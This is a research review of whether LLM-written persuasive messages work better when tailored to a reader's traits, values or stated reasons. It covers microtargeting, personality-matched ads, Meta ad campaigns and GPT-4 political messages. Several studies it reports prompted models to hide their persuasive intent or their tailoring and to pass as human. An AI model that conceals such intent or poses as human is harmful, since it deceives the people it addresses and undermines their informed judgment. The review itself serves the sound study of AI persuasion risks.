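# How the specificity of a message affects the persuasiveness of language-model agents

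## What makes a message general or specific, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change what someone believes, favours or does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write persuasive text in seconds and can write a different text for every reader. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments in politics, public health, marketing, charity and misinformation. It lists personalization as one of five factors that affect how well a model persuades, though personalization helped in some studies and added nothing in others. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because researchers have tailored different things, compared the tailored messages with different alternatives and measured different results.

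In this report, the persuader is the agent, usually a language model, that tries to change a mind, and the persuadee is the person or model whose mind it tries to change.

### Four degrees of specificity

Suppose that a persuader wants people to eat less meat. It can fit its message to the persuadee to four degrees:

1. **The same text for all.** Everyone reads that a diet with less meat is cheaper, healthier and easier on the climate. This is a general message, which many papers call "generic".
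2. **A text fitted to traits or group.** A student reads about the price of lentils and a retired man about blood pressure. When the traits are recorded attributes such as age, party or religion, the usual name is microtargeting.
3. **A text that answers the person's stated reasons.** Someone who wrote that they tried a month without meat and felt tired gets a reply about iron and protein, and nothing about the climate.
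4. **A conversation that adapts at each turn.** The same person accepts the point about protein, then admits that the real obstacle is a partner who loves steak. The model leaves protein alone and turns to meals the two could share.

Everything below the first item is a tailored message: the persuader wrote or chose it with information about the individual who receives it.

The biggest step in the list is probably the one from traits to stated reasons. A trait is only a clue to a person's concerns, the things that matter to them and that an argument can address or bring up. The retired man may not care about his blood pressure but care a lot about pigs. A persuader that knows only his age has to guess at his concerns. It guesses much less if it has his reasons in his own words, but it first has to get them by asking him or finding them in what he writes.

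A chatbot can be interactive and still general, for example if it gives everyone the same three arguments. The exchange alone may hold a person's attention longer than a leaflet would, so if a chatbot is more persuasive than a leaflet, tailoring is not necessarily the reason.

"Specific" can also mean containing concrete facts, which is easy to confuse with being tailored to the reader. A general message can include the emissions from a kilogram of beef, the cost of a portion of beans, or the result of a named diet trial, while a message tailored to busy parents may say only that they want the best for their families. Researchers measure a model's information density by counting the fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation. Density and tailoring can vary separately, but if both increase together in an experiment, researchers cannot tell which of them persuaded people.

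### How a prompt carries personal data or a strategy

A language model writes in response to a prompt, the text it receives as input, so its messages can be tailored without further training. An experimenter writes a prompt template with blanks, and software fills them in for each participant. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that inserted participants' answers about their demographics and politics into prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4 in real time. In the meat example, the completed prompt might read, "Write 200 words to persuade a religious, retired 68-year-old man to eat less meat."

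The model still has to infer what such a man is likely to care about, and it may get this wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts point to earlier evidence that language models reproduced the opinions of narrow demographic groups poorly, even when told to role-play a member of the group. So when microtargeting fails, the reason may be that tailoring does not work, or only that the model misjudged the group.

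A strategy prompt is an instruction about how to argue, and it need not contain anything about the reader. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave their models a shared instruction to get a person to sign a petition without revealing the persuasive intent, followed by one of eight strategies. One strategy was to help the person plan when, where and how to act, and another was to supply new facts about the issue. Each strategy prompt was the same for everyone who received it, but in a conversation a general strategy soon produces specific text. For example, a plan for eating less meat depends on who cooks the person's meals.

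### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

The easiest outcome to collect is perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing readers say they find a message. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, measured it with a five-point agreement scale for political ads that did or did not match the reader's personality. These ratings can differ from a message's actual effect. A vegetarian may rate a leaflet against eating meat highly but have nothing left to change, while a reader who finds it preachy may still eat less meat afterwards. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overstate success because people give socially desirable answers or are responding to a hypothetical question.

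Researchers dispute how much the difference between rated and measured persuasiveness matters. The two tend to correlate, but a broad correlation does not establish that the higher-rated of two messages will persuade people more, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know. Tailoring may make ratings less reliable, since readers can like a text simply because it seems to be about them.

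Attitude change is a more direct measure. Participants rate their agreement with a claim such as "I should eat less meat", often on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researcher compares those who received the message with a control group that did not. Many studies also ask the question before the message and compare how much each group's answers shifted. The control group accounts for opinions that people already hold, and sometimes change, without the message. Noels and colleagues cite a propaganda experiment in which about 24% of people who had read no article agreed with its thesis, compared with 47% of those who had read a version by a human writer. The article's estimated effect is therefore the difference of about 23 points. Most researchers measure attitudes minutes after the message, and follow-ups weeks later are rare.

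One experiment in the survey is close to the running example. A brief conversation with ChatGPT weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, but not their beliefs that it is nice or normal. We can't safely infer from this how much meat they went on to eat.

The last measure is behaviour, such as signing, giving or buying. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both attitudes and behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. People who talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the control group to sign a real petition in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Yet the conditions that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second,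 and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Prompting the model to give facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for shifting attitudes and the worst for producing signatures, although it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points.

This conflicts with an older result. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared outcomes within 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If that holds for language models too, a researcher can test tailoring on attitudes and expect messages to rank the same way on intentions and behaviour.

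The newer evidence is suggestive but limited. A moderate correlation can go undetected with only fifteen data points, or eight, and the eight strategies' effects on signing varied little, from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The split between attitudes and behaviour still has a plausible explanation. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not yet support the petition, and the effects on signing among people who already did. Changing a committed meat eater's mind and getting a sympathetic one to order a meatless meal may likewise be different tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues list personalized versus generic messaging among the comparisons that now need behavioural outcomes, but their experiments did not vary tailoring, so it is still unknown whether its effects on attitudes carry over to behaviour.

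### What a tailored message has to beat

Almost any competent message is more persuasive than no message, so comparing a tailored message with no message cannot show that tailoring helped. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, make the same point about storytelling. Comparing a story with no message can show that telling the story is better than saying nothing, but not that it is better than a plain argument, which is what someone who has already decided to send a message wants to know.

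Comparing a model with a human writer is an equally poor way to measure the effect of specificity. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations), but only one of their 12 estimates came from a condition with personalized messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a large gap on a behavioural outcome: people who talked with the AI gave away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than people who talked with professional canvassers. However, a model differs from a canvasser in knowledge, speed and fluency, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of how either used information about the donor.

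A tailored message should be compared with a strong general message from the same model. Hackenburg and Margetts compared four groups. One received no message, one received the best message that GPT-4 could write without personal data, one received a message written for their true profile, and one received a message written for a false profile, which is called false personalization. If the message for the true profile persuades more than the message for the false one, the content of the profile made a difference. But there is reason to tailor only if the message for the true profile also beats the best general message, because a wrong profile can make a message less persuasive than no profile would.

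*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise compared a single generic message, a microtargeted message and interactive conversations in one study. Nearly all of these treatments shifted attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither microtargeting nor conversation was demonstrably more persuasive than the generic message.

Such small gaps are normal. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a message writer faces, such as whether to use stories or statistics, emphasize gains or losses, or tailor the message to a culture. The typical difference between the two options was a correlation of about 0.10, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and the option that did better on average could easily do worse in the next study. They stress that both messages can work well even when the difference between them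 is small. An experiment on tailoring can therefore have enough participants to show that a message persuades but far too few to detect what tailoring added.

### The arithmetic of tailoring

Write t(i, m) for the effect of message m on person i, in points of attitude change, and E for the average over all people. A persuader that sends one message to everyone does best with the message that has the highest average effect. A persuader that knows everyone perfectly sends each person the message that works best on them. The most that tailoring can add is the difference:

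maximum gain = E[max over m of t(i, m)] − max over m of E[t(i, m)]

The gain is never negative, since the perfectly informed persuader could always send everyone the general message. It is zero if the same message is best for everybody, even when some people are much easier to move than others. For example, if the health argument shifts one person by 10 points and another by 1, but beats every other argument for both, tailoring adds nothing. Tailoring helps only when different people have different best messages. Hackenburg and Margetts note that a body of earlier research found this to be rare in politics, with the same messages moving different groups in broadly similar ways.

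As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people care about their health and 40% about the environment. An argument about meat moves people 8 points if it matches their concern and 2 points if it doesn't. Sending everyone the health argument moves them an average of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points, while sending everyone the environmental argument moves them an average of 4.4. Perfect tailoring moves everyone 8 points, so tailoring can gain at most 2.4 points over the health argument.

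No real persuader guesses perfectly. If a persuader identifies the right concern for a share q of people, tailoring yields 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q points. Tailoring breaks even at q = 0.6, where it yields 5.6 points, because sending everybody the health argument is the same as guessing "health" every time and being right for 60% of them.

The general message in this calculation is weak. A writer could instead put both arguments into a single text. Suppose that this combined text moves everyone 7 points, slightly less than a perfect match because half of it is irrelevant to each reader. Tailoring is then more persuasive only if 2 + 6q is greater than 7, so the guess must be right more than five times in six, and even perfect guessing gains only 1 point.

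With the same invented numbers, the apparent benefit of perfect tailoring depends heavily on the alternative:

| Alternative | Effect of the alternative (points) | Apparent benefit of perfect tailoring (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 8 |
| Argument for the wrong concern | 2 | 6 |
| One of the two arguments at random | 5 | 3 |
| Best single argument | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| One text with both arguments | 7 | 1 |

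Five teams could study this population, each using a different row, and correctly report benefits ranging from 1 to 8 points.

Noels and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same logic. They argue that personalization has "strictly more degrees of freedom" than a general message, so the useful question is which method of personalization gains most, and how much. This is right about the best possible persuader. A careful system could send the combined text whenever it was less than five-sixths sure of a person's concern. If its confidence was accurate, it would lose nothing on average by tailoring its other messages, whereas a system that tailors every message on a hunch could end up less persuasive.

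### Microtargeting before language models wrote the messages

Political campaigns faced this calculation first. Interest in targeted messages grew after the 2016 US election, when it became widely known that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, estimated how much such targeting adds to persuasion. MIT News describes the method in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or received only basic information about a policy, either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model to predict which ad would work on whom. In the second phase, more than 5,000 new people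 received the basic information, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics.

Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. The absolute gain can still be small. If the best single ad moves people 2 points, a 70% gain adds 1.4 points. Targeting on more characteristics brought no further gain. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is "clearly not mind control", but that campaigns that don't use it may be giving up some persuasive power.

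In a later British experiment, reported in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) divided climate messages into components, such as an opening about energy security or a pledge of tax incentives, and assembled them to suit each person's predicted tastes. They compared these targeted messages with a single broad message built from the components that were most popular overall, much like the combined text in the invented example. Support for net-zero policies was 42% in the control group and 52% among people who received the broad message. The broad message was more persuasive than the targeted ones except among people who already favoured climate action.

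Sorace and colleagues also found that messages people were predicted to dislike reduced support by more than well-matched messages raised it. A wrong guess can therefore lower support, not just fail to raise it. If the mismatched argument about meat reduced support by 2 points, tailoring would yield an average gain of 10q − 2 points, and the persuader would have to guess right nine times in ten to equal the combined text.

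Both teams worked with a fixed stock of ads or components. A language model can write a new argument for every person, which raises the first term of the formula. It can also write a better general message than most campaigns had before, which raises the subtracted term.

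## Advertisements and appeals matched to personality

To tailor a message, someone has to find out what a person is like and then write something that suits them. By the early 2020s, software could do much of the first task, for example by estimating personality from Facebook likes, but human writers still had to do the second. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested whether ChatGPT could do the writing. They ran four studies, with seven sub-studies and 1,788 participants in all, on ads for iPhones, Nike sneakers and a weekend in Rome, and on appeals for exercise and climate action.

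They matched the ads to four of the "Big Five", the personality traits that psychologists use most. The four were openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and they wrote no ads for the fifth, neuroticism. They matched the exercise messages to whether a person mainly pursues gains or tries to prevent losses. For climate change, they used moral foundations, which are values such as loyalty and fairness that people rely on to judge right and wrong.

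### From a profile to a message

The prompts were short. For extraverts, the researchers asked for an iPhone ad "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and for introverts they changed the description to "reserved and quiet". In all but the last sub-study, the model received no information about any participant. It wrote a small set of messages in advance, and the researchers used questionnaires to work out which participants each message matched.

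The climate speech for people who value loyalty began, "Do you believe in standing up for the people and places that you love?" The speech for people who value fairness began, "Do you believe in creating a fair and just world for all?" The loyalty speech then described rising seas that threaten coastal communities, while the fairness speech described the harm climate change does to people on low incomes. Both speeches followed the same outline, but the model changed part of the argument as well as the tone.

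### Matched against mismatched messages

In the first two sub-studies, participants compared two iPhone ads, one for each end of a personality trait, and rated on an 11-point scale which was more effective. The researchers then tested whether participants' scores on the trait predicted their preference. They used the same scale for the sneaker ads and exercise messages, but for climate change they asked participants to divide 100 points among five speeches by how persuasive they found each one.

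The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.30 for extraversion means that someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.30 standard deviations further towards the extraverted ad.

| Messages | Significant matching effects | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone ads, 120 people | Extraversion 0.40, openness 0.36, conscientiousness 0.29 | Agreeableness |
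| iPhone ads, 471 people | Extraversion 0.29, conscientiousness 0.20, openness 0.16 | Agreeableness |
| Sneaker ads, 192 people | Extraversion 0.19, openness 0.19 | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Exercise messages, same 192 people | None | Gains or losses (0.12) |
| Climate speeches, same 192 people | Fairness 0.25, authority 0.22, loyalty 0.17 | Care, purity |

In the larger iPhone test, some participants learned that an AI had written the ads, and others also learned that it had tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably changed the matching effects.

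In later sub-studies, people rated one message at a time and said how much money they would spend or give. They offered $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad for each standard deviation of extraversion. For each standard deviation of liberalism, they offered about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose climate speeches appealed to liberal values instead of conservative ones. But these participants saw all the versions and named an amount for each. When 320 new people saw only one version of each message, the matching effects on ratings persisted (0.25 for the iPhone and 0.23 for the climate speeches), but the effects on money shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 and were no longer significant.

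All of these are ratings and stated intentions. Matz and colleagues did not measure anyone's support for climate action before and after a speech, and every participant saw a message, so the results cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

A matching effect also does not imply that tailoring helps, since it can appear even when the same ad is best for everybody. On the 11-point scale, 6 means no preference and higher scores favor the extraverted ad. If extraverts average 9 and introverts average 7, personality predicts preference, but both groups still prefer the extraverted ad.

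In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) made a similar comparison for political ads, using only openness. In their first two studies, 1,244 British participants rated ten real Facebook ads from 1 to 5. A language model scored how well the wording of each ad should appeal to people high in openness. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of distance between the reader's openness score and the ad's. But real ads differ in their politics as well as their style, and open people tend to be more liberal, so some readers may have preferred the ads they agreed with.

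Two further studies largely removed that problem by using two versions of the same ad. The researchers gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT a definition of openness and asked them to rephrase each ad for people high or low in it. For each model, they kept the ten pairs whose versions differed most and showed each participant one version from each pair. The effect fell to 0.03 points with ChatGPT and 0.01 with GPT-3, and the GPT-3 effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither study included a general version of the ads.

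Simchon and colleagues reply that small effects matter in close elections. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match moved 2,490 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of the scale. They describe these people as persuaded, but the scale measures only perceived persuasiveness. They defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions.

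People's preference for real ads that match their personality seems robust. Carrella and colleagues found it again in three follow-up studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, and a pop-up warning that an ad was probably microtargeted had no meaningful effect on it.

### One test against a general ad

Matz and colleagues compared tailored ads with general ones only in their last sub-study. They invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and 297 gave usable answers. They picked the trait on which each person was furthest from the middle and had ChatGPT write an ad tailored to it. They had tried giving the model whole profiles, but it wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of combining them into a picture of one person.

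The general ad for Rome included the line "let the magic of Rome enchant you", while the ad for someone low in conscientiousness included "who cares about schedules and plans?" When the researchers counted only the first Rome ad each person saw, the tailored ads scored 0.43 points higher than the general one on a seven-point scale, or 0.31 standard deviations, and their readers were willing to spend $117 more on the trip. When they compared each person's responses to both ads, the differences fell to 0.24 points and $58. They found no significant difference for sneakers in either analysis. Matz and colleagues suggest that a city break offers more to personalize than a shoe.

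The Rome result is Matz and colleagues' best evidence that tailoring adds something, but the general ads were a weak comparison. Each person saw one of five, chosen at random rather than for being the best. The tailored Rome ads printed as examples are also longer, at roughly 95 to 120 words compared with about 70. No participant was deliberately shown an ad written for a different personality, so asking ChatGPT to write for a particular kind of person may simply produce a livelier ad for any reader. Later experiments on donation appeals include such mismatched messages.

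### When the topic matters more than the reader

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, found that matching works inconsistently partly because its effect depends on the topic and the trait. They had GPT-4 write messages in Chinese about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness and conscientiousness, and 189 participants compared the high and low versions. Of the four combinations of topic and trait, only flu vaccination and conscientiousness produced a matching effect, with conscientious people preferring the vaccine message written for them.

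The wording of the ads may explain what went wrong. For traditional people, the model advertised the watch's "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments". For open and artistic people, it called the watch "a timepiece of art" and "a creative extension of your individuality". The artistic version has the right style but hardly mentions what the watch does, so even a reader who likes the style gets a weaker argument.

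Xu and colleagues therefore used what they call semantic anchoring: they told the model which features every version had to cover, such as health monitoring, calls and mobile payment, and let only the presentation vary. With 219 new participants, matching had effects of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations in three of the four combinations and a smaller, non-significant effect in the fourth. In a third study, with 210 people and five new topics, 16 of 18 comparisons were significant. However, the 18 comparisons came from only six pairs of texts, and participants judged each pair on three closely related questions.

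The third study also shows why even a reliable matching effect may be of little use. Nearly everyone has an idea of what a music festival is like, and an ad that fits this idea does well with all kinds of people. On average, participants preferred the extraverted festival ad by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. The largest matching effect in the study, meaning the gap between people high and low in a trait, was 0.68. The less extraverted half of the audience was therefore at most about 0.34 below the average, and must still have preferred the extraverted ad overall. An organizer would gain nothing by splitting the audience by extraversion instead of sending everyone that ad. The same reasoning applies to disaster donations, where people generally preferred the warm, agreeable appeal.

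For bottled water, however, participants had no overall preference between the two versions of the ad, so matching the version to personality could at least improve on sending everyone the same one. Xu and colleagues therefore advise advertisers to test for a shared preference first, and to rely on personality mainly when there isn't one. They did not test an ad written for a general audience, which might have done better than either version.

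The same pattern may explain a result in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), in which 400 people chose among four one-line ads for a fictional phone. GPT-3.5 wrote one ad for open people and one for neurotic people, and human writers did the same. The model's ads received 51.1% of the choices and the human ones 48.9%, effectively a tie. Since all four ads were tailored, this comparison can't show whether tailoring helped. However, the two openness ads together took 58% of the choices in a sample that the researchers had not selected for openness, perhaps because novelty is a good way to sell a phone.

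Each participant had also rated one of the ads on its own. People high in openness gave the model's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. Because this compares different readers of the same ad, the gap may only show that people who like new things like any new phone. Neurotic readers rated the model's ad for neurotic people slightly lower than others did, but the difference was not significant. Meguellati and colleagues suspect that ads put people off by echoing their worries without offering safety.

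Their second study did not tailor the ads. They had newer models write phone ads based on four general principles of persuasion (expert authority, popularity, rational argument and scarcity) and added AI-generated images. Of 800 people, 59.1% preferred the AI ad to a human-made one. This share was highest for authority, at 63.0%, and only 51.5% for scarcity. The models, the images and the task had also changed since the first study, so the results don't show that general principles work better than tailoring. They do suggest that a model can now write a strong ad without knowing anything about the reader.

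### Ads on a live platform

People who rate ads for a researcher pay attention to them, but people scrolling through Instagram may not. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran ads written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 on Meta's platforms. The ads promoted a Guardian article about a hard trek across Corsica. The researchers tailored them to age and gender, not personality, so this is a test of tailored ads more broadly.

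Separate campaigns in the UK targeted women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. Each campaign had five versions of the ad: a picture with no text, a general text and three tailored texts. One tailored text addressed the group in its own style ("Fellow adventurers (55+)"), another added themes the group was supposed to like, and the third used details from the article that suited the group. The table shows the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise engaged with each ad.

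| Audience | Picture only | General text | Tailored style | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 or over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that tailoring did not consistently improve engagement, and that the tailored style reduced it among older adults. However, their statistical model compares each text with the picture alone, and comparing the tailored style with the general text is more useful. The tailored style did 6 points better than the general text among women and young adults and 5 points worse among older adults. Each gap is roughly 2.4 standard errors, calculated from the rounded percentages. That would be significant for a single planned test, but it is only suggestive when twelve comparisons were possible.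 The figures are compatible with tailoring helping some groups and hurting others, but also with it having no effect.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because Meta helps to choose who sees each ad. Its testing tool divides the audience into groups, one for each version, but within each group an algorithm shows the ad to the people it predicts will engage. That prediction depends partly on the text. The algorithm might show the general ad to people who click on almost everything and the tailored ad to people who click less often. The general ad could then get more clicks even if every individual would have preferred the tailored one. The engagement rate combines the effect of the text with the effect of who saw it, and the experiment cannot separate them.

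In a further experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues found that an ad's text affects whom Meta shows it to. They ran ads with no restrictions on age or gender and recorded whom the ads reached. With the picture alone, 63% of the people reached were men. Adding text in a style aimed at women lowered this to 54%. Text with details chosen for young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%, but text addressed to people over 55 lowered their share from 14% to 8%.

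The researchers also surveyed 800 people away from the platform. Among women, 42% found the general ad the most appealing of the four texts, far more than chose any tailored one, yet that ad had the lowest engagement among women in the live campaign. The algorithm may account for part of the discrepancy, but the result is still a reason not to predict clicks from stated preferences. Clicks are also weak evidence that an ad persuaded anyone.

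### The case for personalized persuasion

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the 2024 ChatGPT studies, restate the case for tailoring in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026). They define personalized persuasion as fitting a message's content to "an individual's unique preferences, needs, and motivations". They argue that generative AI addresses the "identification-customization" challenge, the need to learn what matters to a person and to write a message that reflects it. A chatbot might do both, since people confide in it and it can ask them questions. Teeny called the result "the industrialization of influence" in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026).

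Teeny and Matz focus more on what better information about people could make possible than on the ads that models have written so far. They suggest that demographics may be too broad to help much, while values, preferences and past behaviour should allow a closer fit. Most experiments have used a single trait. A model could combine many, though people might find too close a fit creepy. They propose classifying studies by the source and type of the personal data, the complexity of the tailoring and how the message reaches the person.

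This is a reasonable account of why some studies might miss an effect. Teeny and Matz had already cautioned in 2024 against treating one null result on political messages as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the point in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. But Kellogg Insight also reports, as a common theme of the research, that individualized messages perform better than generic ones. The experiments on personality give that claim little support, because most of them compared matched messages with mismatched ones, and the one direct comparison with general ads found a benefit for Rome but not for sneakers. The wider literature is also still divided, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), a paper on how models adapt to people's physiological signals.

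## Political messages written from voter data

Hackenburg and Margetts ran an experiment with 8,587 American adults. Unlike most of the personality studies, it measured attitudes instead of ratings and compared tailored messages with a strong general one.

### Profiles, prompts and groups

Each participant first reported ten facts: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers chose these attributes because earlier work on microtargeting had used them and a real campaign might find them in a voter database.

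The web application then assigned people to groups at random. About 10% read no message, 16% read a general message, 10% read a message written for a false profile and 64% read one written for their true profile. For each person in the last group, the application gave GPT-4 one, three, five, seven or nine of their attributes, so the researchers could test whether more data helped.

For a tailored message, GPT-4 received a short prompt that listed the attributes of "person X" and requested an argument of around 200 words that would persuade person X to accept a political position. Separate standing instructions required GPT-4 to use the attributes to choose its arguments, tone and style, but never to mention them, so that the reader would not notice the tailoring. The general version left out the profile and requested an argument that would persuade "a person". Both versions included an instruction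 to pass as human. The false profiles went into the same prompt as the true ones.

The application also picked one of four issues at random for each person: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. On privacy, GPT-4 had to argue against stronger rights. Participants then answered five questions about how much they supported the position.

### A general message that was hard to beat

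The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people, compared with those who read nothing.

| Issue | General message | True profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

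On average, the general messages moved people 1.37 points more than the messages written for their true profile. If tailoring made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 23% of such experiments (P = 0.226). The gap varied widely between issues. Tailored messages did significantly worse than general ones on China and NATO, and somewhat better on privacy, though not significantly. No message detectably changed views on renewable energy, probably because nearly everyone already supported it.

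On privacy, messages written from true and false profiles worked equally well. But on NATO, messages written from the reader's true profile moved people by 5.62 points, while those written from a false profile had almost no effect. GPT-4 evidently could make some use of a correct profile, but it was more persuasive without one. Fitting the argument to a particular person seems to have weakened it more than the information about that person strengthened it.

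One possible reason is that a 200-word message has little space, so an argument chosen for a retired Baptist teacher replaces one that might have persuaded almost anybody. The instructions also didn't give the model the option to ignore a profile that was useless for the issue.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive case for a position may depend little on who is listening. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have been right about a group's typical view but treated every member as typical. They suspect that the last problem comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Earlier research suggests that this method pushes models towards the most common opinion in a group. A Democrat who disagrees with most Democrats about NATO would then get a message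 written for a typical Democrat, even though the profile was accurate.

The tailoring may also have made the text sound less natural. People who read messages tailored to their true profile were 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written them than people who read general messages. The researchers had told GPT-4 to pass as human because people tend to think less of a message once they know an AI wrote it.

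### More attributes, and different ones

Messages based on nine of a person's attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one (P = 0.805). In a straight line fitted through all five levels, each additional attribute added 0.13 points, which was not significant either (P = 0.20). The slope was positive for three issues and negative for NATO.

This is weaker evidence against richer profiles than it looks. A slope of 0.13 amounts to about one point over the eight steps from one attribute to nine, and the P-value is compatible with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of about 2.6 points. The result also doesn't show whether adding a different kind of data would help, since the ninth attribute came from the same list of ten.

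The kind of attribute a message drew on made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness, either on any one issue or overall. Messages that used party, for example, did no better than messages that used gender or location. This is surprising, because party and ideology should predict someone's view of NATO far better than gender does. The researchers did not test combinations of attributes, so they could have missed a pair that works better than either attribute alone.

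The effect of tailoring did not differ significantly by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. It did differ by age, with the tailored messages persuading people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people. Because six traits were tested, one such difference could easily have arisen by chance, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment before anyone bases a campaign on it.

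### What the null result can exclude

The general message scored 1.37 points higher than the tailored one, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). This does not show that the two were equally persuasive. The P-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points in favor of the general message to about 0.9 points in favor of the tailored one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from this kind of tailoring. A gain of 0.9 points would be about a seventh of the general message's effect. An advantage of 70%, the largest that Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found for targeted video ads, would have meant a gain of more than 4 points here.

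The two results are compatible, because Tappin's team could choose ads using earlier test results, while GPT-4 had to predict what would work from its general knowledge. The null result shows that GPT-4 could not use a voter's profile to write a better message, but not that doing so is impossible.

A benefit of half a point also falls well inside the interval, and might matter in a close election. A later series of British experiments with about 77,000 people was better able to detect an effect of that size. The uncertainty is greater for a single issue. On digital privacy, for example, the figures are consistent with a gain of up to about 4 points.

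Much of the uncertainty seems to come from the choice of issues rather than the number of people. Judging from the P-values for the separate issues, chance differences between participants contribute a standard error of only about 0.6 points to the average, but the overall P-value implies a standard error of about 1.1. The pooled analysis probably allowed the effect of tailoring to vary by issue. If so, another 8,000 people reading about the same four issues would narrow the interval only a little, while an experiment with 40 issues could narrow it a lot. It would also be fair to conclude that tailoring made GPT-4's messages less persuasive on average across these four issues.

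In a University of Oxford news release (2024), Margetts said that the research goes some way towards challenging the "grand claims" that leaders of big tech firms have made about microtargeting. That is a reasonable reading if the claims are about large effects from a single written message by GPT-4 as it was in July 2023. The sample was more liberal and Democratic than the country as a whole.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that their findings might be "a lower bound" on what models can do with personal data. More recent models may well guess people's concerns better, but that makes tailoring more useful only if the models' general messages have improved less than their tailored ones.

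### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

Teeny and Matz, whose own studies had found that people prefer ads matched to their personality, responded in a letter to the same journal. They used its title to call on researchers to understand "when", not "if", generative AI can make personalized persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts published a reply that addresses two explanations Teeny and Matz gave for the null result.

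The first is that GPT-4 didn't personalize the messages enough, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had asked participants what sort of person would find the message most compelling, and tailoring had only a slight effect on the answers. People who read a message written for their true profile were 4.3 points more likely than readers of a general message to say it would suit someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Most people thought that every kind of message would appeal both to people like them and to people unlike them.

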